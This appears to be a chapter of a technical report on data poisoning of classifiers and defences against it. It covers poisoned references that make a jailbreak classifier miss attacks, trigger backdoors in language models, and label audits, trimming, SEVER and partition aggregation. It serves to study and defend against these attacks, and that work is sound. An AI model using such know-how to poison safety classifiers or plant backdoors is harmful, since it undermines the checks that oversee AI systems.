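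Huang and colleagues also used poisoned references to make the classifier miss jailbreaks.

The researchers describe rapid response as part of Anthropic's safeguards, but they ran their experiments on a system they built from Llama Guard, Google's Gemini models and public data. The results show a weakness in the method, but a company's own system may have checks that this one lacked. Before publishing, the researchers disclosed the attack to the organisations they thought it might affect.

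### Protecting the generator

One defence is to inspect each reference before it reaches the generator. Huang and colleagues used another language model for this, which missed 10.3% of the poisoned references and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on some versions of the attack, missing 24.1% of the references that targeted coding prompts.

At the average detection rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned references to get 18 past the inspection. The inspection would catch the other 157 or so, which should alert the operator. An attacker who sent only 18 would get about two through, enough for six or seven training examples. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how much harm those few examples would do.

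The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged reference. Removing only the injection worked badly. In 35% of correctly flagged cases nothing was left, and 56% still contained traces of the injection. Discarding the whole reference is safer, but the operator loses an example of a jailbreak that works.

The other defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. The share of harmless law questions that the classifier blocked in the attack on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues point out that a resistant generator may be worse at writing varied jailbreaks. The loss may be small, though, since Peng and colleagues got their results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

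Huang and colleagues warn against relying on either result. They wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to the defences, while other researchers have beaten SecAlign and several detectors with adaptive attacks. Huang and colleagues expect automated attacks to find an injection that works on any generator. That may be too pessimistic for a private system, because an outsider can't see what the generator wrote and would have to wait until the classifier was retrained to find out whether an attempt had worked.

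Stopping the injection would still remove most of the danger. When the researchers targeted the same company names with modified jailbreaks but no injection, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of the harmless prompts. An operator could also check what the generator writes, since a question about contract law looks out of place among jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues warn that a strict filter might remove the variety that makes the generated examples useful.

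### Does the share or the number matter?

All these results come from training sets of about 6,000 examples, so they don't show whether an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of poisoned examples. If an operator used 60,000 examples, and each reference still produced about three of them, an attacker would need 180 poisoned references if the rate matters but only 18 if the number does. Adding clean data would therefore protect the classifier in the first case but help very little in the second.

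Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

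The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. However, they tested only a few simple backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that normally follows.

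Two later studies of fine-tuning also found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as the training set grows. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that about 32 were enough to poison a prompt-screening classifier, whether it trained on 8,000 or 33,000 examples. However, their attacker was an insider who could change labels.

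*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its attack makes a language model favour a person, country or religion by training it on short, ordinary-looking answers from a model that had been told to love that target. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, a poisoning rate of 40% in both cases.

A reader commenting on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post by the same researchers, suggests an explanation. Draganov and colleagues wanted to change the model's behaviour in general, so every clean example counteracts the change. Souly and colleagues wanted to change it only when a rare trigger appears. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model out of its response to it.

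A rough count shows how this could apply to a prompt classifier. Suppose 60 poisoned examples mention a company, and so does one in every 1,000 harmless examples:

| Harmless examples in training | Harmless examples that mention the company | Share of all mentions labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 67% |
| 300,000 | 300 | 17% |

If no harmless example mentions the company, the attacker's share of the examples that do stays at 100% however much clean data the operator adds. A neural network does more than count mentions, but rare words were also the easiest to poison in SpamBayes. On this view, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the examples that contain the targeted feature. The attacker still needs enough of these examples for the model to learn from, which may be why 100 documents failed in Souly and colleagues' tests.

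The share of poisoned prompts can also matter when an operator re-sets a classifier's threshold so that 1% of stored harmless prompts reach it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that poisoning 1% of the stored prompts left the classifier flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. With ten times as many stored prompts, an attacker would need about ten times as many poisoned ones.

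### When clean data makes poisoning stronger

So far, clean data has either weakened the poison or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also make poisoning work when it would otherwise fail.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The results contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German, and none of anyone else's. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training didn't explain the change.

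Every poisoned example contained both the name Michael and a request to continue a list, so the model could link German to either one. It tended to link German to the lists, which were more prominent, and the later questions didn't involve lists. In the clean examples, lists alone did not go with German, which left the name as the feature to link to German.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

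L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean prompts resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated examples leave it at 0.03. The formula does not explain why, in some experiments, enough poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

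One experiment used a small image classifier, which is closer to the detectors that security companies use. The researchers added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, which they had never poisoned, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered more than the amount.

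The number of poisoned examples also mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the language model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer Michael in German. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they designed themselves, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a classifier that screens prompts.

In the attack on the name "ChatGPT", the classifier blocked 19% of harmless prompts about Claude when the poisoned prompts resembled the harmless WildChat prompts in the training set except for the name, and 48% when the poisoned prompts came from a different source. The similar harmless prompts made the attack more precise, and so harder to notice, because the name was then the main difference between the poisoned and harmless prompts. An operator who adds more harmless prompts may therefore help the attacker unless some of them contain the targeted name.

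These results also show the risk of testing a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone. The 5,000 number lists would have passed such a test, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the operator mixed them with clean data.

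## Weighting reporters and auditing labels

An operator can weaken a poisoning attack before training begins by giving some reports less weight, correcting suspicious labels and discarding examples that would harm the model. The easiest measures to apply depend only on who sent a report.

### How much one account counts

In the earlier voting example, a service blocked a sender while at least 80% of the votes said "spam". It took 126 fake "not spam" votes to lift a block that 900 people had supported. Suppose the service now gives every account a reporter weight, which sets how much its vote counts. If honest voters have a weight of 1 and fake ones a weight of w, the attacker needs

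k > [S(1 − t)/t − H] / w

With a weight of 0.1 for new accounts, that is 125/0.1, or more than 1,250 fake votes.

The formula assumes that all honest voters have old accounts. If a fifth of them have new accounts, the service discounts their votes as well, and 1,026 fake votes are enough. On a service that opened last week, every account is new, so the weights cancel out and the attacker needs 126 again.

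Honest new users are worst off when an attacker targets them specifically. If a spammer writes only to people with new accounts, the 900 complaints count as 90 and the 100 honest "not spam" votes count as 10. Thirteen old accounts can then lift the block by voting "not spam".

Old accounts aren't hard to get. An attacker can open 126 accounts, wait until their votes count fully, and then vote. Stolen accounts require no wait because they come with their owners' history. Weighting votes by account age therefore makes fake votes slower or more expensive to produce, but it would hardly hinder a spammer who already controls thousands of hijacked accounts.

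Account age also doesn't stop one account from voting thousands of times. An operator can cap each account's reports or, as Bursztein also suggests, give them weights that shrink as the account reports more. An account's first report could count as 1, its second as 1/2 and its third as 1/3. A thousand reports from one account would then count as 7.5. For the spammer who cast 63 votes from each of 1,000 hijacked accounts, the total weight would fall from 63,000 to about 4,700. But this rule also discounts the most diligent honest reporters and, like a cap, doesn't affect accounts that vote only once.

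### Weights that accounts earn

A reporter's record of accurate reports is better evidence than their account's age. The anti-spam company Cloudmark built its filter on this idea, as its founder Vipul Ved Prakash and Adam O'Donnell described in their 2005 ACM Queue article, *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*. When a user reports a message, Cloudmark's software reduces it to fingerprints, short codes that should stay the same when a spammer makes small changes. A fingerprint enters the catalogue of known spam only after several trusted users have reported it. If it also matches legitimate mail, the system stops relying on it. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes how the reporters' reputations determine the message's reputation, and how the accuracy of their reports then updates their own reputations.

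Cloudmark kept many of the details to itself. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published a complete system of the same kind. Each account has a trust score T between 0 and 1. When the system recognises a message as spam, some of the first people to report it gain trust:

T → T + α(1 − T)

An account that calls such a message "not spam" loses trust:

T → T − βT

An account can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but it loses trust with every false "not spam" report. Starting from zero, its score after n daily gains is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1 and the system trusts accounts with a score of at least 0.9, a new account needs 22 days of correct reports. If β is 0.9, one false report then cuts its score to 0.09, and the account needs another 21 days to recover.

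The system labels a message as spam once the trust scores of its trusted reporters add up to more than a threshold. "Not spam" votes don't enter this sum, so the 126 fake votes would only ruin the accounts that cast them. But honest "not spam" votes can't stop a harmless newsletter from being labelled as spam either. Zheleva and colleagues wanted a way to recognise genuine corrections, but they had little data because the mail provider they studied received about 30,000 "not spam" reports a day, compared with 1.5 million spam reports.

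A patient attacker can still earn trust and then use it to get a newsletter blocked. In some of the tests, the threshold was 0.2% of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, about 70 fully trusted accounts could reach it. A spammer gives up little to earn trust, since they can do it by reporting competitors' spam. They can also be the first to report their own, because they know when it will arrive. Zheleva and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead of the very first.

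They also simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious and sent half of the reports. Malicious users reported spam correctly 30% of the time and called it "not spam" 70% of the time. These are some of the results, with a trust threshold of 0.9:

| Gain rate α | Loss rate β | Malicious share of trusted users | Share of honest users who were trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
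| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

The strictest setting excluded every malicious user, but it also excluded more than a fifth of the honest users, who made mistakes too. A slow gain in trust with a mild penalty seems like a better tradeoff here. However, even under the strictest setting, more malicious users became trusted when they reported correctly more often.

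Malicious users who become trusted can do harm by staying silent. If the system acts only when a set percentage of all trusted users report something, each silent account raises the number of honest reports needed.

In the test on real reports, the 34,803 trusted users were fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts, yet 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had slipped past the existing filter were reported by at least one of them. That share dropped significantly when the system required more than one trusted report. The researchers couldn't measure false positives, because nobody had labelled the legitimate mail, and they saw no sign of attackers in the data.

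Weighted reports can still be wrong, so Bursztein's rule against letting feedback trigger penalties directly applies to them too. If 70 trusted accounts suddenly report the same newsletter, the provider should review the newsletter and check whether those accounts tend to vote together before blocking it.

### How often honest reports are wrong

Honest people also produce bad labels. In Britain, anyone can report a suspicious text message by forwarding it to 7726, which spells SPAM on a phone's keypad, and some phones have a button for it. Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, examined 1.35 million reports that one mobile network received between March and July 2024. They sorted the 530,555 different texts as follows:

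| Type of text | Share of different texts |
|---|---|
| Scam | 40.27% |
| Spam, such as unsolicited advertising | 35.12% |
| One-time password | 1.35% |
| Unknown, with a link that no scanner flagged | 23.26% |

Whether these reports are good labels depends on what the detector is for. If the network labelled every reported text as a scam, at least 36% of the labels would be wrong. For a filter against unwanted texts in general, only the reports of passwords are clearly mistakes. People may report those because a stranger mistyped a phone number and the code came to them.

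Some reports may be accidental, since the phone's menu puts "delete" next to "delete and report". A provider that lowered a reporter's weight for every accidental report would soon distrust a lot of honest people.

The percentages are approximate. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the texts with keywords and GPT-4o, a language model, which agreed well but not perfectly with people on a sample of 384. The keywords for spam included "opt out", which a scammer could easily add to a text. The reports also cover only texts that had already got past the network's filter, so they are weak evidence about text messages as a whole.

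### Correcting labels from similar examples

If most labels are right, an example whose label differs from those of similar examples is suspicious. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) turns this into a procedure. For each training example, the operator finds the k most similar examples and their most common label. The operator changes the example's label to that one only if the share of those k examples with it reaches a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1.

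Paudice and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, including one of spam and legitimate mail. The simulated attacker knew the training data and chose the label changes that would do the most damage. Flipping 20% of the labels in the mail dataset multiplied the classifier's error rate by 4.5. Relabelling returned the error rate to about what it was with clean data. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, because it changed some correct labels.

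These results are encouraging, but each training set had only 100 examples, of which the attacker flipped 20 labels. The operator needed another 100 trusted examples to choose k.

The method works best against attackers who try to do as much damage as possible with each wrong label. A wrong label does the most damage on an example that clearly belongs to the other class, where it also stands out most from its neighbours' labels. Wrong labels near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail are harder to spot because the neighbours' labels are already mixed.

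Relabelling can also backfire when most of the neighbours are wrong. In the earlier example of a spam campaign that reached 10,000 inboxes, 40% of the recipients reported it and the operator assumed that the unreported copies were harmless. Each copy's nearest neighbours are other copies, and 60% of those have the wrong label. With a large enough k, relabelling would change nearly all of the 4,000 correct labels to "harmless", even if no attacker interfered. An operator can avoid this by treating near-identical messages as one item with one label.

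### Confident learning

Another way to find wrong labels is to train a model and see where it confidently disagrees. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, divide the data into four parts, train on three and have the model judge the fourth, then repeat this until it has judged every example without having trained on it. For each class j, they then calculate a threshold

t_j = average of p_j(x) over all examples labelled j

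where p_j(x) is the probability that the model gives to class j for example x. The method flags an example as mislabelled if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold. The operator can then remove the flagged examples and train again.

Suppose the model gives files labelled malicious an average probability of 0.9 of being malicious. The method then flags a file labelled harmless with a probability of 0.93 but not one with 0.85, although the model still rates that file as probably malicious. Using the average as the threshold adjusts for models whose probabilities for one class are consistently too high or too low.

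Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MalWhiteout*, applied confident learning to Android malware. They took 11,594 apps with reliable labels, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and ran the method with two different malware detectors:

| Flagged by | Apps flagged | Labels that really were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 989 | 969 (98%) |
| Only one detector | 500 | 170 (34%) |

Removing only the apps that both detectors flagged would find about 84% of the wrong labels and lose 20 good examples. Removing every app that either detector flagged would find 98% but lose 350. The complete system, which also compares related apps, judged over 94% of the labels correctly even when 30% were wrong.

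Real labelling mistakes are harder to find than random ones. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so that every malicious file is equally likely to be labelled harmless. In practice, antivirus products miss new kinds of malware far more often than familiar ones. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that MalWhiteout does poorly on new malware that VirusTotal missed. The paper's own tool looks for files that the model is unusually uncertain about. With about 41% of the labels wrong, it reached an F1 score of 80%, a measure that combines the share of wrong labels a method finds with the share of its flags that are right.

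A test outside security found a similar weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a review of 40,000 scanned documents. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. With its default settings, confident learning found fewer than a quarter of these pages. It also estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6%, so an operator relying on that estimate would have thought the data much cleaner than it was.

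Rare threats create the opposite problem, because a model may find them hard to learn even when their labels are right. In *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues sort Android malware into families, groups of related programs. One dataset they cite has 1,530 samples of its largest family and only 14 of another. Their system removes the labels that the model finds hardest to fit and guesses new ones, but gives uncertain guesses about rare families very little weight. Without this precaution, an audit might wrongly relabel the first few examples of a new threat. When 30% of the samples had disguised code, the system classified 87% of all samples correctly, but only 78% of those from rare families.

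Confident learning also takes four extra rounds of training, which matters for a detector that retrains often. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the finished model. On images, the audit separated wrong labels from right ones about as well as confident learning did, but that result doesn't show whether it would work on an attacker's labels.

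### Expert review on a budget

*ThreatIntel-Andro* (2025) argues for expert-verified labels because antivirus products can make the same mistakes. But experts can check only a small share of the files.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, worked out how to allocate a limited number of reviews. Their detector retrained every week on files from VirusTotal. For training, the system labelled a file malicious if antivirus products detected it or the current model gave it a very high score. It sent the highest-scoring remaining files to a reviewer until it reached the review limit, and labelled everything else harmless.

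Sending the highest-scoring files for review led to a detection rate 17 percentage points higher than sending the files about which the model was least certain. The system labels unreviewed files harmless, so a review changes a label only when it finds malware.

In tests on 1.1 million files, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector found these shares of malware:

| Reviews per day | Malware detected |
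|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 80 | 89% |
| 80, with imperfect reviewers | 82% |

The imperfect reviewers recognised 90% of malicious files and mislabelled 5% of harmless ones as malicious. The first ten daily reviews each added about half a percentage point, while the next 70 each added less than a fifth of a point.

Eighty reviews a day covered roughly one in 15 files, as the dataset averaged around 1,200 different files a day. Those files were only about 1% of what VirusTotal received, so reviewing the same share at full volume would take about 8,000 reviews a day. The experiment also used no human reviewers. Miller and colleagues took the "expert" verdicts from antivirus scans made at least eight months after each file first appeared, and added random errors to simulate imperfect reviewers. The errors caused by a file designed to deceive analysts would not be random.

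Rechecking old labels also helps, because antivirus companies learn about new malware over time. At a false positive rate of 1% and with no reviews, the detector found 76% of malware. Revealing each file's final label four weeks after the file appeared raised this to 80%, and doing so after one week raised it to 84%. Both improvements are best cases, because real antivirus products may take longer to recognise a file.

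Miller and colleagues designed the reviews to find missed malware, which leaves gaps a poisoner could exploit. Harmless files that antivirus products wrongly detect, like the altered ones that fooled Microsoft, would enter the training data labelled as malicious without a review. A malicious file with a low score wouldn't reach a reviewer either. An attacker could also use up the review budget by submitting 80 harmless but suspicious-looking files a day. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen files, including those already labelled malicious, would make all three attacks less reliable, but reviewers would find less malware with the same budget.

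### Testing what each message does

The RONI defence ("reject on negative impact") measures a message's effect on the filter and ignores the reporter and the label. Nelson and colleagues proposed it against the attacks on SpamBayes. The operator draws 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from mail already in the training pool, then trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message. The operator compares the two filters' errors on the 50 test messages. After five such trials with different samples, the operator rejects the new message if it causes too many extra errors on average.

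The training sets are tiny so that a single message has a measurable effect on the filter. In a set of 21, one message makes up nearly 5% of the data, and a message containing a whole dictionary does obvious damage. In a set of 10,000, its effect would be lost in the noise.

Nelson and colleagues tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any limit between those numbers caught all the attack messages without flagging any ordinary spam.

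The test showed a clean separation, but it was small. Finding no false flags among 120 messages is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5% of messages wrongly rejected. The candidates also included no legitimate mail. An attacker might stay below the limit by spreading the dictionary over many shorter messages, each of which does less damage.

RONI failed completely to distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. These attacks raise the spam scores of words in one future message, such as a rival company's bid. If none of the 50 test messages resembles the bid, the poisoned filter classifies them about as well as before. The operator could add some earlier bids to the test messages, but would first have to guess what the attacker wants to block. A golden set, the trusted examples on which an operator tests a retrained model, can also lack examples that resemble the attacker's target.

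Another obstacle is computation, since checking a million messages would take at least five million small training runs. SpamBayes mostly counts words, so each run is quick, but a large neural network would need far more computing. Paudice and colleagues also criticise this approach for scaling badly.

### When all the labels agree

Most label audits need some correct labels to compare with the wrong ones. *Differential Training*, another method for cleaning Android malware data, explicitly assumes that most apps are labeled correctly. An attacker can leave most labels in the dataset correct and still control every label in a small subset of it.

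Suppose a day's data contain 10,000 items, and 40 of them are copies of a new phishing message that the attacker's accounts have labelled harmless. The nearest neighbours of each copy are other copies with the same wrong label. Confident learning trains on about 30 of the copies before it checks the labels of the other ten, so it may well predict the attacker's label for those ten. The model then gives the message a low score, so the expert doesn't see it. RONI doesn't detect the problem if the test messages contain no similar phishing.

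A random check doesn't depend on the model or the other labels. If an expert reviews 80 of the 10,000 items at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 40 copies is about 27%. If the attacker sends 40 more every day and the expert keeps reviewing at the same rate, the chance rises to 89% within a week. An attacker who needs only a few examples, or only one day, will usually go undetected.

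Checking labels can't catch padded spam, because it is correctly labeled as spam. An expert could still reject a message that contains a whole dictionary, but a sales pitch that mentions a rival company's products and staff looks like any other spam.

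## Training methods that tolerate poisoned data

Label audits miss some poison, such as padded spam. An operator can limit the damage from the rest with a training method that either drops disruptive examples or caps the number of verdicts that poisoned examples can change.

### Dropping what the model fits badly

Poisoned examples pull a model away from the honest data, so a model trained on honest data should fit them badly. Trimmed training fits a model, drops the examples with the largest loss and refits the model on the rest. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents TRIM, a version for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a house price, from a weighted sum of features.

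Suppose p of the N training examples are poisoned. TRIM looks for the n = N − p examples that a single model can fit best:

minimise L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where |I| = n

Here θ stands for the model's weights, I is the set of examples to keep and D_I is their data. L is the average squared error, plus a penalty on large weights in some versions. Checking every set is out of the question, since 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones give more than 10^139 of them. TRIM takes a shortcut:

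1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure the model's error on all N examples and keep the n with the smallest errors.
3. Fit the model again to those n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

TRIM took a few dozen rounds at most. The tests used data on drug doses, loans and house prices, with poisoning rates of 4% to 20%. Without a defence, the worst attack multiplied the model's squared error by about 156. With TRIM, the error was usually within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

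Jagielski and colleagues also proved that if there are α poisoned examples for every clean one, the best solution to TRIM's objective fits at least a share 1 − α of the clean examples with an error no more than 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's loss. With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, the error on at least four fifths of the clean examples is no more than 1.25 times that loss. The bound doesn't cover the remaining fifth, and an attacker who wants to block one company's mail needs errors on far fewer examples than that. The bound also applies only to the best solution, which the shortcut may not find.

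TRIM also needs p, the amount of poisoned data, as an input, but the attacker chooses it. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning* (2020) tested guesses from 0% to 10%. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded good data.

A small example shows how poison can survive trimming. Suppose the model is an average, the honest values are 8, 10, 10 and 12, and the attacker adds one more value. If the attacker adds 30, the average rises from 10 to 14, but TRIM drops the 30 and the average returns to 10. If the attacker adds 13, the four most tightly clustered values are 10, 10, 12 and 13. Discarding the honest 8 therefore minimises TRIM's objective, but it gives an average of 11.25, which is further from 10 than the 10.6 obtained without trimming.

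Poison can also keep its loss low in other ways. A filter that already classifies a sales pitch as spam fits a copy padded with dictionary words well, so trimming would probably keep that copy. If an attacker supplies many similar examples with the same wrong label, a flexible model learns them and their loss falls. Like a label audit, trimming may also discard the first honest examples of a new threat. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey that lists a trimmed-loss method among the training-time defences, concludes that most of them remain "largely ineffective" against correctly labelled poison and stealthy backdoors.

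### Poison built to pass the filters

Researchers tested most early defences against attackers who did not take the defence into account. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attackers who design their poisoned data to evade the filter, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

One study tested five automatic filters on a linear classifier. The first removed messages far from the average of their class, and the second did the same but measured distance only along the line between the two class averages. The others removed messages with high loss, messages outside the main directions of variation (as in the PCA traffic detector), and messages far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

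The attacker added about 124 messages to a training set of 4,137 Enron emails, an increase of 3%. The classifier's error rose from 3% to about 24%, whichever filter the operator used. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. The filters did stop all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but those attacks weren't designed to evade them.

The attacks relied partly on clustering poisoned messages together, so that each had close neighbours and didn't look like an outlier. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on this kind of classifier, since a set of poisoned examples made up of copies of only two, one per class, can do as much damage as a varied set of the same size. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

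To get past the high-loss filter, the attacker first chooses a bad model for the operator to end up with. This decoy fits the clean training mail tolerably but makes many mistakes on the test mail. The attacker then looks for poison that the decoy fits well. If training ends up near the decoy, the poison has low loss and the filter does not remove it. Choosing poison this way raised the error under the high-loss filter from 10% to 23.7%.

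Poison that makes up 3% of the training data can add 21 percentage points of error because a single example can add a great deal to the loss that training minimises. Training uses this smoother loss because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. If training did minimise the number of mistakes, an attacker with 3% of the data could add at most 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1 percentage points, of error on the training set.

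The attacker in these experiments had unrealistic advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test messages and the training method. When the operator used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the high-loss filter reduced the damage significantly, but the other four filters did not, so keeping the training method private seems worthwhile. The attacker could also choose the contents and labels of the poison, and an attack that only flipped labels did much less harm. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that need not form sentences, so a person might spot them at once. The same attacks barely affected a classifier for the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Still, the spam result shows that stopping past attacks is not a good enough reason to trust an automatic outlier filter.

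### Looking at which way examples pull

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) tests a different filter against the attacks of Koh and colleagues. The filter examines each example's gradient, a list of numbers that describes how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the loss on that example. Poisoned examples must have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction to keep the model's weights away from the values it would learn from clean data.

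SEVER trains the model, calculates every example's gradient g_i and subtracts the average gradient ḡ. It then finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most, and gives each example the score

τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)²

SEVER drops the examples with the highest outlier scores, retrains the model and repeats the process. ANTIDOTE used medians to keep poisoned data from dominating its measure of spread. SEVER uses ordinary variance, which poisoned data can dominate, and relies on that effect to find the poisoned examples.

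On the Enron mail with 1% poison, the worst attack raised SEVER's error to 7.3%. The worst attacks on simpler defences, which included dropping high-loss messages, raised error to between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks but was much higher for the other six, reaching 13.5%. In those six, the model had classified some of the poison correctly by a comfortable margin, so those examples had zero gradients and SEVER could detect them only after removing the rest of the poison. A third round of filtering brought the error down to at most 7.4% for all six.

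These are good results, though 7.4% is still more than twice the error on clean data. The researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and they used the true amount of poison to decide how many messages to drop. They reported the attack settings that hurt SEVER most, but the attack method was designed to beat other filters, so one designed to beat SEVER might raise the error further.

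SEVER's theoretical guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of features grows, which is useful for mail with thousands of distinct words. The guarantee assumes that the gradients of honest examples don't vary too much in any direction. SEVER is also likely to miss a small targeted attack, since a few messages about one rival company may not affect the main direction of variation.

### Splitting the data between many models

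Partition aggregation limits the influence of poisoned examples without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash function turns each example's contents into a number that determines its part. The k models then vote on each new item. Adding a poisoned example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

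Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a message is spam. Each vote the attacker flips reduces the lead of 110 by two, so 55 flips tie the vote at 125 to 125. The verdict therefore stays "spam" despite any 55 poisoned examples if ties go to "spam", or any 54 if ties go to "harmless".

In general, the certified bound is

ρ = ⌊(n_1 − n_2 − t) / 2⌋

where n_1 and n_2 are the votes for the top two classes, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the operator checks each rival and takes the lowest result.) The bound can never exceed half the number of models. It counts added and deleted examples, so changing an existing example or its label uses up two, because the altered version may land in a different part.

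This proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a good test score covers only known ones. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data.

The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. These are results from Levine and Feizi for two sets of images, with the total training time on one graphics processor:

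| Images | Models | Accuracy | Changes to the training data that at least half of test verdicts provably survive | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

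The method suits the digits because even a model trained on 50 of them is right 77% of the time. With the photographs, using more models lowered accuracy and weakened the bound. An operator can train the models in parallel, but classifying each new item still takes k predictions instead of one.

Levine and Feizi did far better on the photographs when they assumed that the attacker could change only labels. All the models could then learn what the pictures look like from the whole collection, without using the labels. With 250 models, accuracy was 90.3%, and half of the classifications stayed the same when 124 labels were changed. A mail provider can't make this assumption, because spammers write the messages.

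### Tighter bounds

The basic proof assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand and combine the results. If every model in the 180-to-70 vote needed three changed labels to flip, and ties went to "spam", an attacker would need 56 × 3 = 168 changes to overturn the verdict, so the bound would rise to 167.

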